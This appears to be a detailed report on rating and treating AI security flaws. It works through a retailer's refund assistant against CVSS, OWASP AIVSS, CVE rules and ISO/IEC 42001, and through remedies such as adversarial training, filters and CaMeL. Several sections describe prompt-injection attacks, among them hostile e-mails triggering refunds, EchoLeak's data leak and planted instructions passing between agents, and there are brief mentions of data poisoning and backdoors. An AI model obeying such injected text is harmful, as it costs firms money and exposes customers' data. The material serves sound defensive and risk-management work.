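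Two assessors can score the same attack differently on reproducibility, which seems useful for AI because it concerns how reliably an attack works. One might score the refund attack 2 because a single e-mail rarely succeeds, while another might score it 10 because anyone can keep sending e-mails. If the other four scores are 3, 9, 2 and 9, the average is 5.0 with the first score and 6.6 with the second.

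Averaging also lets ease of attack outweigh harm. A nearly harmless flaw that anyone can find and exploit (1, 10, 10, 1, 10) averages 6.4, while a flaw that exposes every customer but is hard to find and exploit (10, 3, 2, 10, 2) averages 5.4.

### CVSS version 4.0

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of technical flaws from 0 to 10. FIRST, a US non-profit that supports security incident response teams, released the current version, 4.0, on 1 November 2023.

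An assessor chooses values for 11 Base metrics. Five describe the attack: where the attacker must be, what defences they must evade, what other conditions must hold, what privileges they need, and whether another person must take part. The other six describe the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability in the vulnerable system and in other systems. Threat metrics can adjust the score for known exploitation, and Environmental metrics can adjust it for a firm's circumstances.

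CVSS version 4.0 takes scores from a lookup table rather than adding up points. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) explains that the system's designers grouped about 15 million combinations of values into 270 sets and used experts' comparisons to put the sets in order. A flaw's score depends on its set, with a small adjustment for its position within that set. *Vulnerability Metrics*, from the US National Vulnerability Database, rates scores of 0.1 to 3.9 as low, 4.0 to 6.9 as medium, 7.0 to 8.9 as high, and 9.0 to 10.0 as critical.

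The refund attack comes over the network, needs no privileges and does limited damage to integrity, which gives a Base score of 6.9. The address disclosure scores 8.7 if the assessor rates the loss of confidentiality as high, but also 6.9 if they rate it as low, so the ranking depends on that judgement. An assessor publishes each score with a *vector string*, a short code that lists every value chosen, so a reviewer can see the judgement at once, which few matrices allow.

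#### Where CVSS fits AI badly

CVSS has no input for how often an attack succeeds. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), the attack complexity metric does not account for the number of attempts. The attack requirements metric is more relevant, because it covers attacks that depend on conditions outside the attacker's control and may need several tries. Using it would lower the refund attack's score from 6.9 to 6.3, whether the attack worked 1.5% or 60% of the time.

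The harm from a hostile e-mail also depends on the assistant's tools. If a flaw needs a particular configuration, the Base score is calculated with that configuration in place. A supplier whose assistant has an optional refund tool would therefore score the flaw with the tool switched on. A customer who has switched it off can correct the score with Environmental metrics, but only if they know to do so.

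CVSS only partly covers harm to outsiders. Its metrics for other systems can include human safety, but FIRST puts monetary losses and the number of customers affected outside the scope of CVSS. CVSS also has no good way to account for a customer who loses a refund because the classifier wrongly marks her as a fraudster.

Finally, many products may use the same model. A tendency to obey hidden instructions could be harmless in a program that suggests recipes but serious in one that pays refunds, so each product needs its own score. But separate scores hide the risk that the products could all fail together. If the retailer used one model for three assistants, it should link the three findings in its records.

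#### The defence of CVSS

Much of this criticism is aimed at using CVSS to measure risk, which it was never meant to do. NVD states that "CVSS is not a measure of risk", and FIRST warns against using Base scores alone to assess risk. The designers expect a firm to combine severity with its own information about money, customers and legal duties.

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* shows how much local information can change a score. In its example, a flaw that gives complete control of a device scores 9.3, but 7.7 if the device is behind a firewall and an intrusion prevention system. The guide adds that a score with no Threat metric is calculated as if a working exploit exists, although only 3 to 5% of publicly catalogued flaws have known exploits.

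This is a good answer to the complaints about money and tools. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about partial success, since even a pure measure of severity should probably distinguish an attack that always works from one that rarely does. The retailer can reasonably use CVSS for ordinary software flaws, such as an outdated video component, and as one input when ranking findings about the assistant.

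### OWASP's scoring system for AI

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) starts from CVSS 4.0 and adds points for what an AI agent can do. *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) dates version 0.8 to 19 March. The security company Spektion (2026) describes version 0.8 as early-stage work and the version in use in mid-2026.

The assessor gives an agent 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of ten factors: autonomy, tools, use of natural language, awareness of context, unpredictability, opacity, memory, changing identity, contact with other agents, and ability to modify itself. With *B* for the CVSS score and *F* for the sum of the factors, the calculation is

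$$\text{AIVSS} = \left(B + (10-B)\times\frac{F}{10}\times T\right)\times M$$

*T* is 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working method exists, and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. *M* is 1.00 with weak or no mitigation, 0.83 with partial mitigation, and 0.67 with strong, tested mitigation.

For the refund attack, the retailer might give 1 each for autonomy and natural language, 0.5 each for tools, context, unpredictability and opacity, and 0 for the rest, which makes *F* 4. With a CVSS score of 6.9 and a *T* of 0.97, the result is 8.1 without mitigation, 6.7 with partial mitigation and 5.4 with strong mitigation. The finding therefore drops from high to medium if the £200 limit counts as a partial mitigation.

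AIVSS handles tools better than CVSS, and the breakdown of its score can suggest what to change. In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually shifts an assistant's goal. The flaw scores 2.1 under CVSS and 7.1 under AIVSS. OWASP advises limiting the agent rather than concentrating on the technical flaw.

But AIVSS does not use the success rate either. Unpredictability raises the score, so a flaw that works occasionally in an erratic agent can outrank the same flaw working every time in a predictable one. OWASP calls the CVSS score a "floor", but strong mitigation lowered the refund attack's AIVSS score below its CVSS score of 6.9. Of OWASP's ten worked examples, seven score as critical and three as high. These examples assume no mitigation, and a firm that made the same assumption would learn little about what to fix first.

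OWASP tells users not to average AIVSS scores and to treat differences within a band as meaningless. It also calls the lowest mitigation value, 0.67, provisional until firms report real results. The retailer could use AIVSS to compare versions of its assistant, but would be unwise to set a release limit at, say, 7.0.

### How risk criteria change the order

Suppose the retailer's written criteria allow up to £40,000 a year in refund fraud but no disclosure of one customer's data to another. The table compares this rule with two simpler ones.

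| Criterion | Refund attack | Address disclosure | Treat first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average monthly loss | £3,000 | £1,000 | Refund attack |
| Loss from one success | £200 | £5,000 | Address disclosure |
| The retailer's written limits | £36,000 a year, within the limit | About 2.4 a year, over the limit | Address disclosure |

Average loss is attractive because it uses the test results directly, but the estimates are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the refund attack's success rate gives a monthly loss of £600 to £8,600. If the disclosure rate comes from one success in 1,000 tests, the monthly loss from disclosure is between about £25 and £5,600. These ranges overlap, so even on this criterion the retailer can't be sure that the refund attack costs more. Neither range includes the uncertainty about how many hostile e-mails will arrive, which is a guess in both cases.

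Using an average also gives every customer's address the same value. Disclosure could endanger someone hiding from a violent former partner, and £5,000 does not reflect that danger. A ranking based only on the retailer's own losses would leave it out.

The written limits are the best of the three rules here. The retailer should set them before it sees the findings, as it should with its acceptance criteria for tests. A decision tree can record limits like these more clearly than a score can. With such a tree, the retailer would first treat any flaw that discloses customer data, then compare the yearly loss from each other flaw with the limit. OWASP is working on a decision-tree method to use alongside AIVSS.

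### When an AI flaw gets a CVE number

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a public list that gives each known flaw a number so that everyone can refer to the same one. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. Under these rules, getting past an "inherently imperfect" detection method should not normally count as a vulnerability unless the method is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw.

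This rule matters for language models because their safeguards are all imperfect. The security company Zafran reports in *No CVE, No Problem* that a CVE working group made a similar distinction for prompt injection. An injection that exposes personal data can get a CVE number, but one that only evades detection generally doesn't. EchoLeak, which leaked confidential data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, received one.

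The affected product is usually an application. Minutes from the CVE Board record the working group's view that most problems arise in applications of models rather than in the models. NVIDIA also argues that a CVE for an individual model is usually the wrong scope. NVIDIA has an interest because it sells AI products, but its argument is sensible where the application's developer can fix the flaw. The argument is weaker for a backdoor in a model's weights, and the CVE rules allow numbering authorities to count maliciously modified products as vulnerabilities.

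*Common Weakness Enumeration*, a listing from Luxembourg's incident response centre, CIRCL, links only 29 vulnerabilities to its prompt injection category. One, published in November 2026, let users reveal a chat assistant's hidden instructions. As with the incident data behind OWASP's list, the small total doesn't show that such attacks are rare.

The retailer's refund attack probably wouldn't get a CVE number, since it affects only one firm's assistant and nobody else needs a name for it. A firm that ranked only numbered flaws would leave it out. Ray Carney of the security company Tenable also pointed out, at a forum held by the CVE Program (2026) in July, that a number does not establish a flaw's priority.

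### Why likelihood ratings age quickly

AI is making flaws easier to find. At the July forum, Deana O'Meara of NVIDIA said that easier discovery had shifted the difficulty to checking and fixing flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reports that the security engineer Jerry Gamblin counted 18,247 new CVEs in the early part of 2026, 27.9% more than in the same period of 2025. AI is unlikely to explain all of the increase, because more organisations now report flaws.

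Robert Hansen of the company Rude Evidence told the CVE Program's forum that the number of disclosed flaws was growing much faster than the number attackers use. A firm should therefore not raise every likelihood rating just because AI has improved.

The refund attack is more sensitive than most flaws to the attacker's costs because it takes only text. At a 1.5% success rate and £200 a refund, each e-mail earns £3 on average. A fraudster who spends ten minutes on each e-mail makes £18 an hour, before allowing for the risk of getting caught. If a language model writes them for a penny each, sending thousands becomes worthwhile, even though the assistant is no more vulnerable than before.

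Better attackers can raise the success rate too. In Google DeepMind's November tests, the same Gemini model resisted far fewer attacks when a stronger model was attacking it. OWASP argues that AI can quickly turn a published method into a working attack, so its multiplier barely distinguishes between the two. CVSS distinguishes between them more, and its Threat metric lowers the refund flaw from 6.9 to 5.5 if a method is public but nobody has reported an attack. OWASP's assumption seems safer for attacks written in ordinary language.

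The retailer should record the number of attempts and the success rate separately, since either can change without the other. It could review both every three months, or sooner if hostile e-mails increase or someone publishes a new attack tool. The refund attack stays within the £40,000 limit only while fraudsters send fewer than about 1,110 e-mails a month, 11% more than the retailer assumed.

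## How do findings become fixes, and what happens when no full fix exists?

Once the retailer has ranked its findings, it chooses a treatment for each one under clause 6.1.3 of ISO/IEC 42001. Clause 8.3 covers carrying out the treatment and checking that it worked. Clause 10.2 applies when the retailer has broken a requirement, which not every vulnerability involves.

### Choosing a treatment: clause 6.1.3

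The organisation first selects a treatment option for each risk. The clause doesn't list the options, but risk managers usually distinguish four: reduce the risk, avoid it by giving up the activity, share it with someone such as an insurer, or accept it. The address disclosure, which the retailer ranked first, affects only a planned version of the assistant that can search all orders, so the retailer can avoid the risk by not releasing that feature. Avoiding the refund attack would mean giving up an assistant that pays refunds, so the retailer chooses to reduce that risk.

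The organisation then determines every control the option needs and compares its list with Annex A. For the refund attack, the retailer might choose a lower refund limit, stricter checks in the refund service and staff approval. Annex A names none of these, so a firm that only picked controls from the annex could miss all three. The comparison still reminds the retailer of supporting measures, such as event logs (A.6.2.8), a way for customers to report harm (A.8.3), and a division of responsibilities with the model's supplier (A.10.2).

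The statement of applicability must include the retailer's own controls as well as those from Annex A. Under a note to the definition in the ISO text, it must also reflect all identified risks and the controls for them. An auditor should therefore be able to trace the link between the refund attack and the £50 limit in either direction.

The last document is the risk treatment plan. Clause 6.1.3 does not specify its contents, but clause 6.2 has a list for AI objectives that also works well for this plan: what the organisation will do, what resources it needs, who is responsible, when the work will be finished, and how the organisation will evaluate the results.

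"Designated management" must approve the plan and accept the residual risk, which is the risk left after treatment. Because this approval happens during planning, managers may be accepting a forecast of that risk before anyone has built the controls. They should decide again once they have test results. It is also sensible to choose a manager whose own launch date doesn't depend on the decision, although clause 6.1.3 does not require this.

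### Checking that the treatment worked: clause 8.3

Clause 8.3 requires the organisation to carry out the plan and verify that it works. If a treatment does not work, the organisation must review it and update the plan. It must also keep records of all treatment results.

Before closing a finding, the retailer should therefore repeat the test that produced it, with at least as many attempts, rather than rely on a developer's note that the code has changed. It should also try new attacks, because a change that blocks the three e-mails that worked may block only their exact wording.

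### When a vulnerability is also a nonconformity: clause 10.2

The standard defines a nonconformity as "non-fulfilment of a requirement". A requirement can come from the standard, a law, a contract or the firm's own rules, or it can be a "generally implied" expectation. A firm may assess a vulnerability and accept the risk without breaching any requirement.

| Situation | Nonconformity? | Reason |
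|---|---|---|
| Hostile e-mails trigger refunds in 1.5% of tests, and the expected loss is within the retailer's limit | No | The retailer has assessed the risk and can accept it |
| The retailer releases the assistant although it failed the release criterion | Yes | The retailer broke its own rule and probably control A.6.2.5 on deployment |
| A developer adds a tool, and nobody repeats the risk assessment | Yes, if the change is significant | Clause 8.2 requires a new assessment |
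| The live assistant gives one customer another's address | Yes | The retailer's criteria allow no such disclosure, and data protection law may not either |
| The supplier's new model fails a test that the old one passed | Not by itself | It becomes one if the retailer fails to review the change, as clause 8.1 requires |

When a nonconformity occurs, the organisation must correct it, deal with the consequences, and consider whether to remove the cause so that it does not recur. This includes looking for similar cases elsewhere. The organisation must then check whether its action worked. If the retailer released an assistant that had failed its test, it might correct this by switching off refunds that day. The cause might be that the launch team could overrule the testers, in which case the retailer should change who signs off a release.

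Clause 10.2 is not specific to AI, and its wording is almost the same as in ISO's template for management standards. The Japanese Standards Association's copy of the template, updated in July 2026, has "XXX" wherever a standard inserts its subject. The clause suits faults whose causes people can remove. Although nobody at the retailer can remove a language model's tendency to follow instructions found in text, they can fix whatever allowed a vulnerable assistant to go live.

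ISO/IEC 42001 goes beyond the template in one respect, because its clause 8.1 also requires organisations to monitor whether their risk controls are effective and to consider corrective action if they are not. A failed control should therefore prompt an investigation even if the failure broke no other rule.

### Remedies and where they act

Some remedies try to remove a weakness from the model, while others leave it in place and limit what an attacker can gain from it. The retailer needs to know which type it is buying, because limiting harm leaves a residual risk that somebody must accept.

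#### Cleaning the data and retraining

If an employee has mislabelled 40 fraud cases, the retailer can correct the labels and train a new classifier from scratch. This removes the weakness if the retailer finds every bad label, but finding them is difficult. The UK government's Code warns that poisoned data is likely to be discovered after training, "if at all", and requires developers to document where public training data came from. The retailer needs the same kind of record for its own labels. If it knows only which employee was dishonest, it may have to discard thousands of that employee's correct labels to remove the 40 wrong ones.

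Until the new classifier is ready, the retailer can go back to the last version trained before the bad labels. The Code recommends that operators keep the ability to restore a "known good state" such as this one. Retraining a small classifier costs little, and the retailer does it every month anyway. Retraining a large language model for each finding may be far too expensive, and a firm that rents its model can't retrain it at all.

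Retraining can also undo earlier fixes. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) reports experiments on image-recognition models in which some attacks that had failed before an update worked after it, even when average resistance had improved. The paper calls these cases "negative flips". A new training method reduced them but did not eliminate them.

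Suppose the old classifier missed 50 of 1,000 known frauds and the new one misses 40. If the old classifier caught 15 of those 40, fraudsters can return to 15 methods that had stopped working. The rule suggested earlier, to reject any classifier that misses more known frauds than the last one, would let this version through because it compares only totals. The retailer should add a *regression test*, which compares the two versions case by case. The retailer could block a release if the new version misses any fraud that led to an earlier finding, and have someone review any other frauds that the old version caught and the new one misses.

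The assistant needs a regression test too. The retailer should keep every hostile e-mail that has worked and send each one to the assistant many times whenever the supplier changes the model.

#### Unlearning

Machine unlearning aims to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data, without full retraining. In principle this would suit poisoning well, but existing methods have often failed to remove the behaviour that the poison caused. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers use the term "machine unlearning", cites tests that found this across several types of attack and model, in which Pawelczyk and colleagues used existing methods to unlearn only poisoned examples.

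A firm that tries unlearning should test for the harmful behaviour itself, because a model may no longer reproduce the poisoned text yet still respond to its trigger. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025) warns that unlearning may also introduce new weaknesses. For the retailer's small classifier, retraining is simpler and more reliable.

#### Adversarial training

Adversarial training adds attacks to the training data along with the correct answers. For evasion, it extends the formula for the attacker's task:

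$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y)\right]$$

The inner part finds the change *δ* that most increases the loss on each example. The outer part adjusts the model's weights, *θ*, to minimise the average of those worst-case losses. The model learns to resist the changes it was trained on, which in the formula are no larger than *ε*. Rewriting a whole claim exceeds that limit, so to resist a fraudster who does this, the retailer would have to train the model on realistic rewrites.

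Adversarial training can reduce a weakness but rarely removes it. When Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences, a model trained to ignore injected instructions withstood nearly all fixed attacks but failed against almost all attacks adapted to it. Adversarial training can also make a model less accurate on ordinary inputs, so the retailer should check how many honest claims the new classifier flags.

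#### Filters

Filters change or check the text that goes into a model without changing the model itself. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes several types. Some use a second model to delete suspicious instructions. "Spotlighting" marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it, and "sandwich prompting" repeats the user's task after the untrusted text. These filters generally depend on how a model has learned to behave, so they offer no firm guarantee, and attacks adapted to them have beaten many of them.

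Filters are easy to add and stop careless attackers, but they make the system less useful because they also block some honest customers. If the retailer receives 20,000 ordinary e-mails a month and a filter blocks 1% of them, 200 customers have to wait for a person to reply.

#### Narrower permissions and human approval

Lowering the refund limit doesn't change the model, which will follow instructions in hostile e-mails as often as before. But with a £50 limit, the retailer knows without an experiment that no automatic refund can exceed £50. The assistant can also settle fewer complaints by itself.

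Permissions can't prevent misuse of an action the assistant must be able to take. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a closed environment that allows outgoing e-mail. An injected instruction can still make the assistant send out sensitive data in a message that looks plausible.

Human approval can catch some of this misuse. Under the UK Code, a firm that uses human oversight as a risk control "shall" design, verify and maintain technical measures to make the oversight reduce the risk. An "Approve" button alone is probably not enough. The retailer's staff should see the order as it appears in the retailer's own records, because a hostile e-mail may have influenced the assistant's summary. The retailer can measure how well staff catch improper requests by planting some among the real ones. If staff approve most of the planted requests, the control is ineffective.

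#### Designs that keep untrusted text from choosing actions

CaMeL is a design for AI agents that separates planning from reading. It develops Willison's "dual LLM" idea, which uses two language models with different rights. Suppose an employee asks an agent to summarise some meeting notes and send the summary to a colleague:

1. A *privileged model* sees only the employee's request. It writes a short program that finds the notes, has them summarised and sends the result to the named colleague.
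2. A *quarantined model* reads the notes and writes the summary. It has no tools.
3. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks which values depend on untrusted text, and checks the firm's policies before each use of a tool. One policy might be that private data can go only to people entitled to read it.

An instruction hidden in the notes can distort the summary, but it cannot add a step to the program. This removes part of the weakness, because untrusted text can no longer choose the agent's actions, even though the model is no better at recognising attacks.

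Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL in systems where one agent delegates tasks to others, running 949 attacked tasks on each of five models. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% when every agent used it. Nearly all the successful attacks without CaMeL were against two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, though Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger, adapted attacks might.

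The remaining attacks succeeded because, when one agent put untrusted text into its instructions to another, the second agent treated the text as a trusted request. In one demonstration, three agents each ran CaMeL, but an instruction planted in a database still made the last one e-mail job applicants' details to an outsider. Sending instructions and data through separate channels stopped all the attacks in the benchmark. If the retailer ever splits its assistant into an e-mail agent and a refund agent, it will need similar separate channels between them.

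CaMeL's main drawback is that agents complete fewer tasks. In a separate benchmark of industrial tasks, it lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Most failures occurred because the privileged model has to write its program before it sees any data. When a CaMeL agent finds something unexpected, it can follow only the paths already in the program, whereas an ordinary agent could change its plan.

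Those experiments ran without security policies, which make CaMeL complete fewer tasks. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on 16 banking tasks with two models. Without policies, it completed 67% and 71% of the tasks. With policies, it blocked every attack in the runs that finished, but completed only 37.5% of the tasks with either model. They also found flaws in how CaMeL's software tracks untrusted values.

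A competing design lets the program declare a particular untrusted value safe to use. It completed between 65% and 75% of the tasks and failed in two of 1,296 attacked runs. In both failures, the user told the agent to read a file and pay whatever it said, after an attacker had replaced the file. Designs like these can't reliably prevent such an attack while still allowing the task, because the user has asked the agent to obey untrusted text. One possible remedy is to ask the user to confirm the payment.

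The retailer has a version of this problem, because CaMeL assumes that the person making the request is trustworthy, and some of the retailer's requests come from fraudulent customers. If the privileged model took its instructions from a customer's e-mail, CaMeL would offer little protection.

The retailer could instead write the program itself, since refunds nearly always follow the same steps. A quarantined model would extract the order number and the reason for the complaint, and ordinary code would do the rest. Hidden instructions could then no longer change which action the system takes, and the retailer would lose little flexibility. A customer could still lie about a parcel arriving broken, but that risk exists with or without a language model.

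| Remedy | Removes the weakness or limits the harm? | Evidence | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning data and retraining | Removes it, if the firm finds all the bad data | The standard against which researchers judge unlearning | Loss of some good data; earlier fixes may fail |
| Unlearning | Aims to remove it | Often fails on poisoned data | Possible new weaknesses |
| Adversarial training | Reduces it | Works on familiar attacks, much less on adapted ones | Possibly lower accuracy on ordinary inputs |
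| Filters on incoming text | Reduce the number of successes | Adapted attacks beat many of them | Delays for honest customers |
| Narrower permissions | Limit the harm | Follows from the design | Fewer tasks done automatically |
| Human approval | Limits the harm | Depends on the staff, so the firm has to measure it | Staff time and slower service |
| CaMeL and similar designs | Remove untrusted text's power to choose actions | Attack success at or near zero in benchmarks | 13 to 22 points fewer tasks in one benchmark, about 30 in another with policies on |

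### When the flaw is in a supplier's model

The retailer can't retrain the hosted model behind its assistant, and may not be able to tell what is wrong with the model. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *AI Third Party Risk Guide* (2026) warns healthcare organisations that suppliers' security and the integrity of their models are hard to verify. *AI flaws & supply-chain risks top new pentesting report* (Lagonsin, 2026) cites figures from the security testing company Cobalt. Three in four organisations consider software from other companies one of their biggest risks, but 86% use suppliers' tools without evidence that anyone has tested their security.

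The contract is the best place to start. Control A.10.2 requires an organisation to allocate responsibilities between itself and its suppliers. The UK Code suggests what to ask for. Developers should share their test findings with the firms that deploy their systems (9.3) and help them evaluate model changes, for example through early access and numbered versions (11.3). They must provide security updates where possible and have contingency plans for when they can't (11.1 and 11.1.1). The Code is voluntary, so the retailer can rely on these provisions only if the supplier has agreed to them.

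When the retailer finds a flaw in the model, it should report the flaw to the supplier but not wait for a fix. The retailer controls everything around the model, so it can add checks in the refund service, switch off a tool or return to an earlier version if the supplier still offers one. The guidance on technical documentation in ISO/IEC 42001 (B.6.2.7) mentions turning off features and rolling back a system as parts of a plan for failures. *Operationalizing CaMeL* describes CaMeL as particularly suitable for firms that can't retrain their models, because it works from outside the model.

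If none of this reduces the risk enough, the retailer can stop using the model for refunds or switch to another supplier, whose model may well have the same weakness.

### Telling other people about a flaw

Provision 3.2 of the UK Code covers threats that developers can't resolve. Developers "shall" tell the system operators about these threats, because operators need the information for their own threat models. The operators "shall" then tell end-users. These warnings "should" describe the risk in detail, including its potential impacts and what the recipient can do about it.

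For the assistant, the supplier would have to warn the retailer that the model sometimes follows instructions hidden in text. A general sentence in the documentation would arguably meet the "shall" requirement, but attack success rates for particular settings and numbers of attempts would be much more useful to the retailer's analyst.

The retailer then has to pass the warning on. The Code defines end-users as employees and UK consumers who use the system, so the term covers the support staff and the customers who write to the assistant. Staff need to know what a suspicious refund request looks like. Customers need less, perhaps a note that the assistant can make mistakes with forwarded messages and an address for reporting a wrong refund. The Code only recommends a detailed description, so the retailer need not publish the wording of the successful attack. Publishing it would mostly help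 fraudsters.

Provision 3.2 sets no deadline and covers only information passed from developers towards users. For reports in the other direction, the Code requires developers and operators to publish a "clear and accessible vulnerability disclosure policy" (6.4). In ISO/IEC 42001, control A.8.3 covers reports of harm from people outside the organisation, and A.8.4 covers a plan for telling users about incidents.

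In ordinary software, researchers commonly report a flaw to the supplier privately, give it time to produce a patch and then publish. The EchoLeak disclosure followed this pattern, with about five months between report and publication. This works less well for AI flaws that have no complete fix, because there is no obvious date on which publication becomes safe. In those cases, the researchers and the supplier would do better to agree a publication date at the start, and to publish any measures that reduce the risk along with the flaw.

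Reports about language models also need more detail than most. If an attack e-mail works 1.5% of the time, a supplier that tries it once will almost certainly see nothing wrong. Even if the supplier tries it 50 times, there is a 47% chance that every attempt fails. A useful report gives the model version, the settings, the number of attempts and the number of successes.

### How many findings get fixed?

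The available figures come from Cobalt, which sells penetration tests (authorised attacks on a customer's systems) and so benefits if firms worry about unfixed flaws. Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse* reports that firms resolved 38.4% of high-risk findings in AI and language-model systems, the lowest rate for any type of system Cobalt tests. The rate was 77.3% for application programming interfaces, through which programs exchange data. The AI rate was up from 21% in the previous year's report, summarised in Cobalt's *Organizations Fix Less Than Half of All Exploitable Vulnerabilities*.

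Cobalt says two flaws are left open for every one fixed. This is a slight overstatement, since a fix rate of 38.4% leaves about 1.6 open for each one fixed. The data come from tests at more than 2,700 organisations, which paid to be tested and so may well take security more seriously than most.

The median time to resolve a high-risk AI finding also rose, from 19 days in 2025 to 36 days in 2026. Cobalt sees this as a sign of progress, which is plausible. The median normally covers only resolved findings, so it rises when firms start fixing difficult flaws they used to leave open.

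Firms may also mean different things by "resolved". One may have rebuilt its system, and another may have added a filter that an adapted attack would defeat. A low rate doesn't necessarily mean neglect, because some of the open findings probably have no full fix, and the firms may have limited the harm and accepted the remaining risk. The retailer should record "weakness removed", "harm limited" and "risk accepted" as separate outcomes to avoid this ambiguity in its own figures.

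### The retailer's treatment plan

The refund attack is only just within the retailer's limit of £40,000 a year, so the retailer decides to reduce the risk. It lowers the assistant's refund limit from £200 to £50, requires staff approval for refunds between £50 and £200, and has the refund service check each request against its own records.

The service also adds up everything it has paid on an order, so the assistant can't get round the lower limit by splitting a refund.

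In the retest, the tester sends 300 hostile e-mails, including adapted ones. An attempt succeeds if an improper request passes the service's checks, whether the service pays it or sends it to staff. None succeeds, but the log shows that the assistant still requested four improper refunds, all of which the service rejected. The model is about as easy to fool as before, but in the cases tested, fooling it no longer gets the attacker a refund.

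| Item | Treatment-plan entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | A hostile e-mail makes the assistant request an improper refund |
| Level before treatment | 3 successes in 200 attempts; about £3,000 a month at 1,000 hostile e-mails |
| Option | Reduce |
| Retailer's own controls | £50 limit; staff approval from £50 to £200; order checks in the refund service |
| Annex A controls | A.6.2.4 testing, A.6.2.6 monitoring, A.6.2.8 event logs, A.8.3 external reporting, A.10.2 and A.10.3 suppliers |
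| Responsible | Head of customer service for approvals; head of engineering for the refund service |
| Resources | About 40 staff hours a month for approvals |
| Check | 300 attempts with no improper request past the service; 20 planted requests to staff each quarter |
| Result | No success in 300 attempts; the first planted requests are due next quarter |
| Outcome | Harm limited; weakness remains |

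If 800 refunds a month exceed £50 and each takes three minutes to check, the checks take 40 hours a month. At £15 an hour, they cost £600.

A run of 300 failed attempts is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 1%, so 1,000 hostile e-mails a month could still produce ten improper refunds, costing £500 at £50 each. The treatment therefore saves about £2,500 a month if the retailer's estimate of 1,000 e-mails is right. With fewer than about 240 e-mails a month, staff approval would cost more than the treatment saves.

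The £500 also depends on the staff, because a fraudster could ask for £200 instead of £50 and hope that somebody approves it. This pays better only if staff wrongly approve more than one in four such requests, which is why the plan includes planted requests.

The operations director, whom the retailer has designated to accept AI risks, could record the decision like this:

> The assistant still follows some hidden instructions, and we know of no complete fix. We accept a residual risk of up to about £500 a month from improper refunds, or £6,000 a year, against our yearly limit of £40,000 for refund fraud. The estimate assumes that at most 1% of 1,000 hostile e-mails a month lead to an improper £200 refund request, and that staff approve at most one in four of those requests. This decision expires after three months, or sooner if the supplier changes the model, the assistant gains a new tool,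 hostile e-mails exceed 2,000 a month, staff approve more than five of the 20 planted requests, or losses exceed £500 in any month.

The retailer could test further before accepting the risk. About 3,000 attempts without a success would lower the estimate to £50 a month. But at £50 a refund and a 1% success rate, fraudsters would have to send more than 6,600 e-mails a month to reach the yearly limit, so the extra tests probably wouldn't change the decision.

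The UK Code acknowledges that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite controls. The director's decision expresses that remaining risk as a figure the retailer can check against its accounts. If losses exceed £500 in a month, at least one of the assumptions is probably wrong. The retailer would then have to find out which, and if the treatment had not worked, clause 8.3 would require it to review the treatment and update the plan.

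## Does threat modelling of AI systems work, and what does a certificate show?

The retailer could plan a treatment for the refund attack only because its analysts had found the threat. How far anyone can rely on such a plan depends on how many threats analysts usually find, and on whether a certificate gives any information about the ones they miss.

### How much do analysts find?

The best-known measurements of threat modelling are from 2015 and concern ordinary software. Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, in *A descriptive study of Microsoft’s threat modeling technique*, observed 57 final-year master's students in computer science. Teams of three to five applied STRIDE to a digital publishing system for newspapers. They had lectures on the method, about 50 pages of documentation and Microsoft's catalogue of possible threats. Security experts then checked the teams' reports. In the study's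 third year, the students analysed a version of the system that already had login and access controls.

| | First two years | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Students and teams | 41 in 10 teams | 16 in 4 teams |
| Average size of diagram | 14 elements | 47 elements |
| Average time per team | 25 person-hours | 74 person-hours |
| Share of reported threats that were correct | 81% | 76% |
| Share of applicable threats that the team found | 36% | 31% |

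Most of what the teams reported was right, but they missed about two thirds of the threats. Results also varied widely between teams. Three teams analysed the part of the system that consumers and advertisers use, and found 15, 38 and 53 correct threats out of about 60. Clause 6.1.2 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires "consistent" results, which STRIDE alone evidently doesn't guarantee.

Teams that rated the search for threats as harder found more of them, but spending longer was not associated with finding more. The students generally seemed unaware of how much they had missed.

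The experts counted a threat as missed if it was in Microsoft's catalogue and applied to the system but did not appear in the team's report. Nobody attacked the system, so the 36% measures how thoroughly the students worked through the catalogue, not how many successful attacks they would have failed to foresee. Professionals might do better than students, although Microsoft reported that most of its practitioners had at most two hours of training, which is less than these students had.

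Threat modelling may also help a firm write better security requirements, which is what it wants from the exercise, but counting threats doesn't measure this. The third-year teams wrote requirements before and after using STRIDE. Beforehand, none of them had defined what an authenticated customer was. Afterwards, they asked for passwords that are hard to guess, sessions that expire and monitoring of suspicious logins. This is weak evidence, because there were only four teams and they had also had more practice by then.

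The times in the study suggest that the retailer, whose diagram has 31 elements, may need longer than the day or so proposed earlier for two people. That would cover a first pass through the questions, but in the first two years the students spent about half their time writing up what they had found.

Starting with the most serious risks may help. In *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, an industrial case study by Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019), participants who considered risk first found twice as many high-priority threats as those who left it until last. The second group found more medium and low-priority threats and finished early. A firm that judged its analysts by the number of threats they listed could therefore favour the group that found fewer serious ones.

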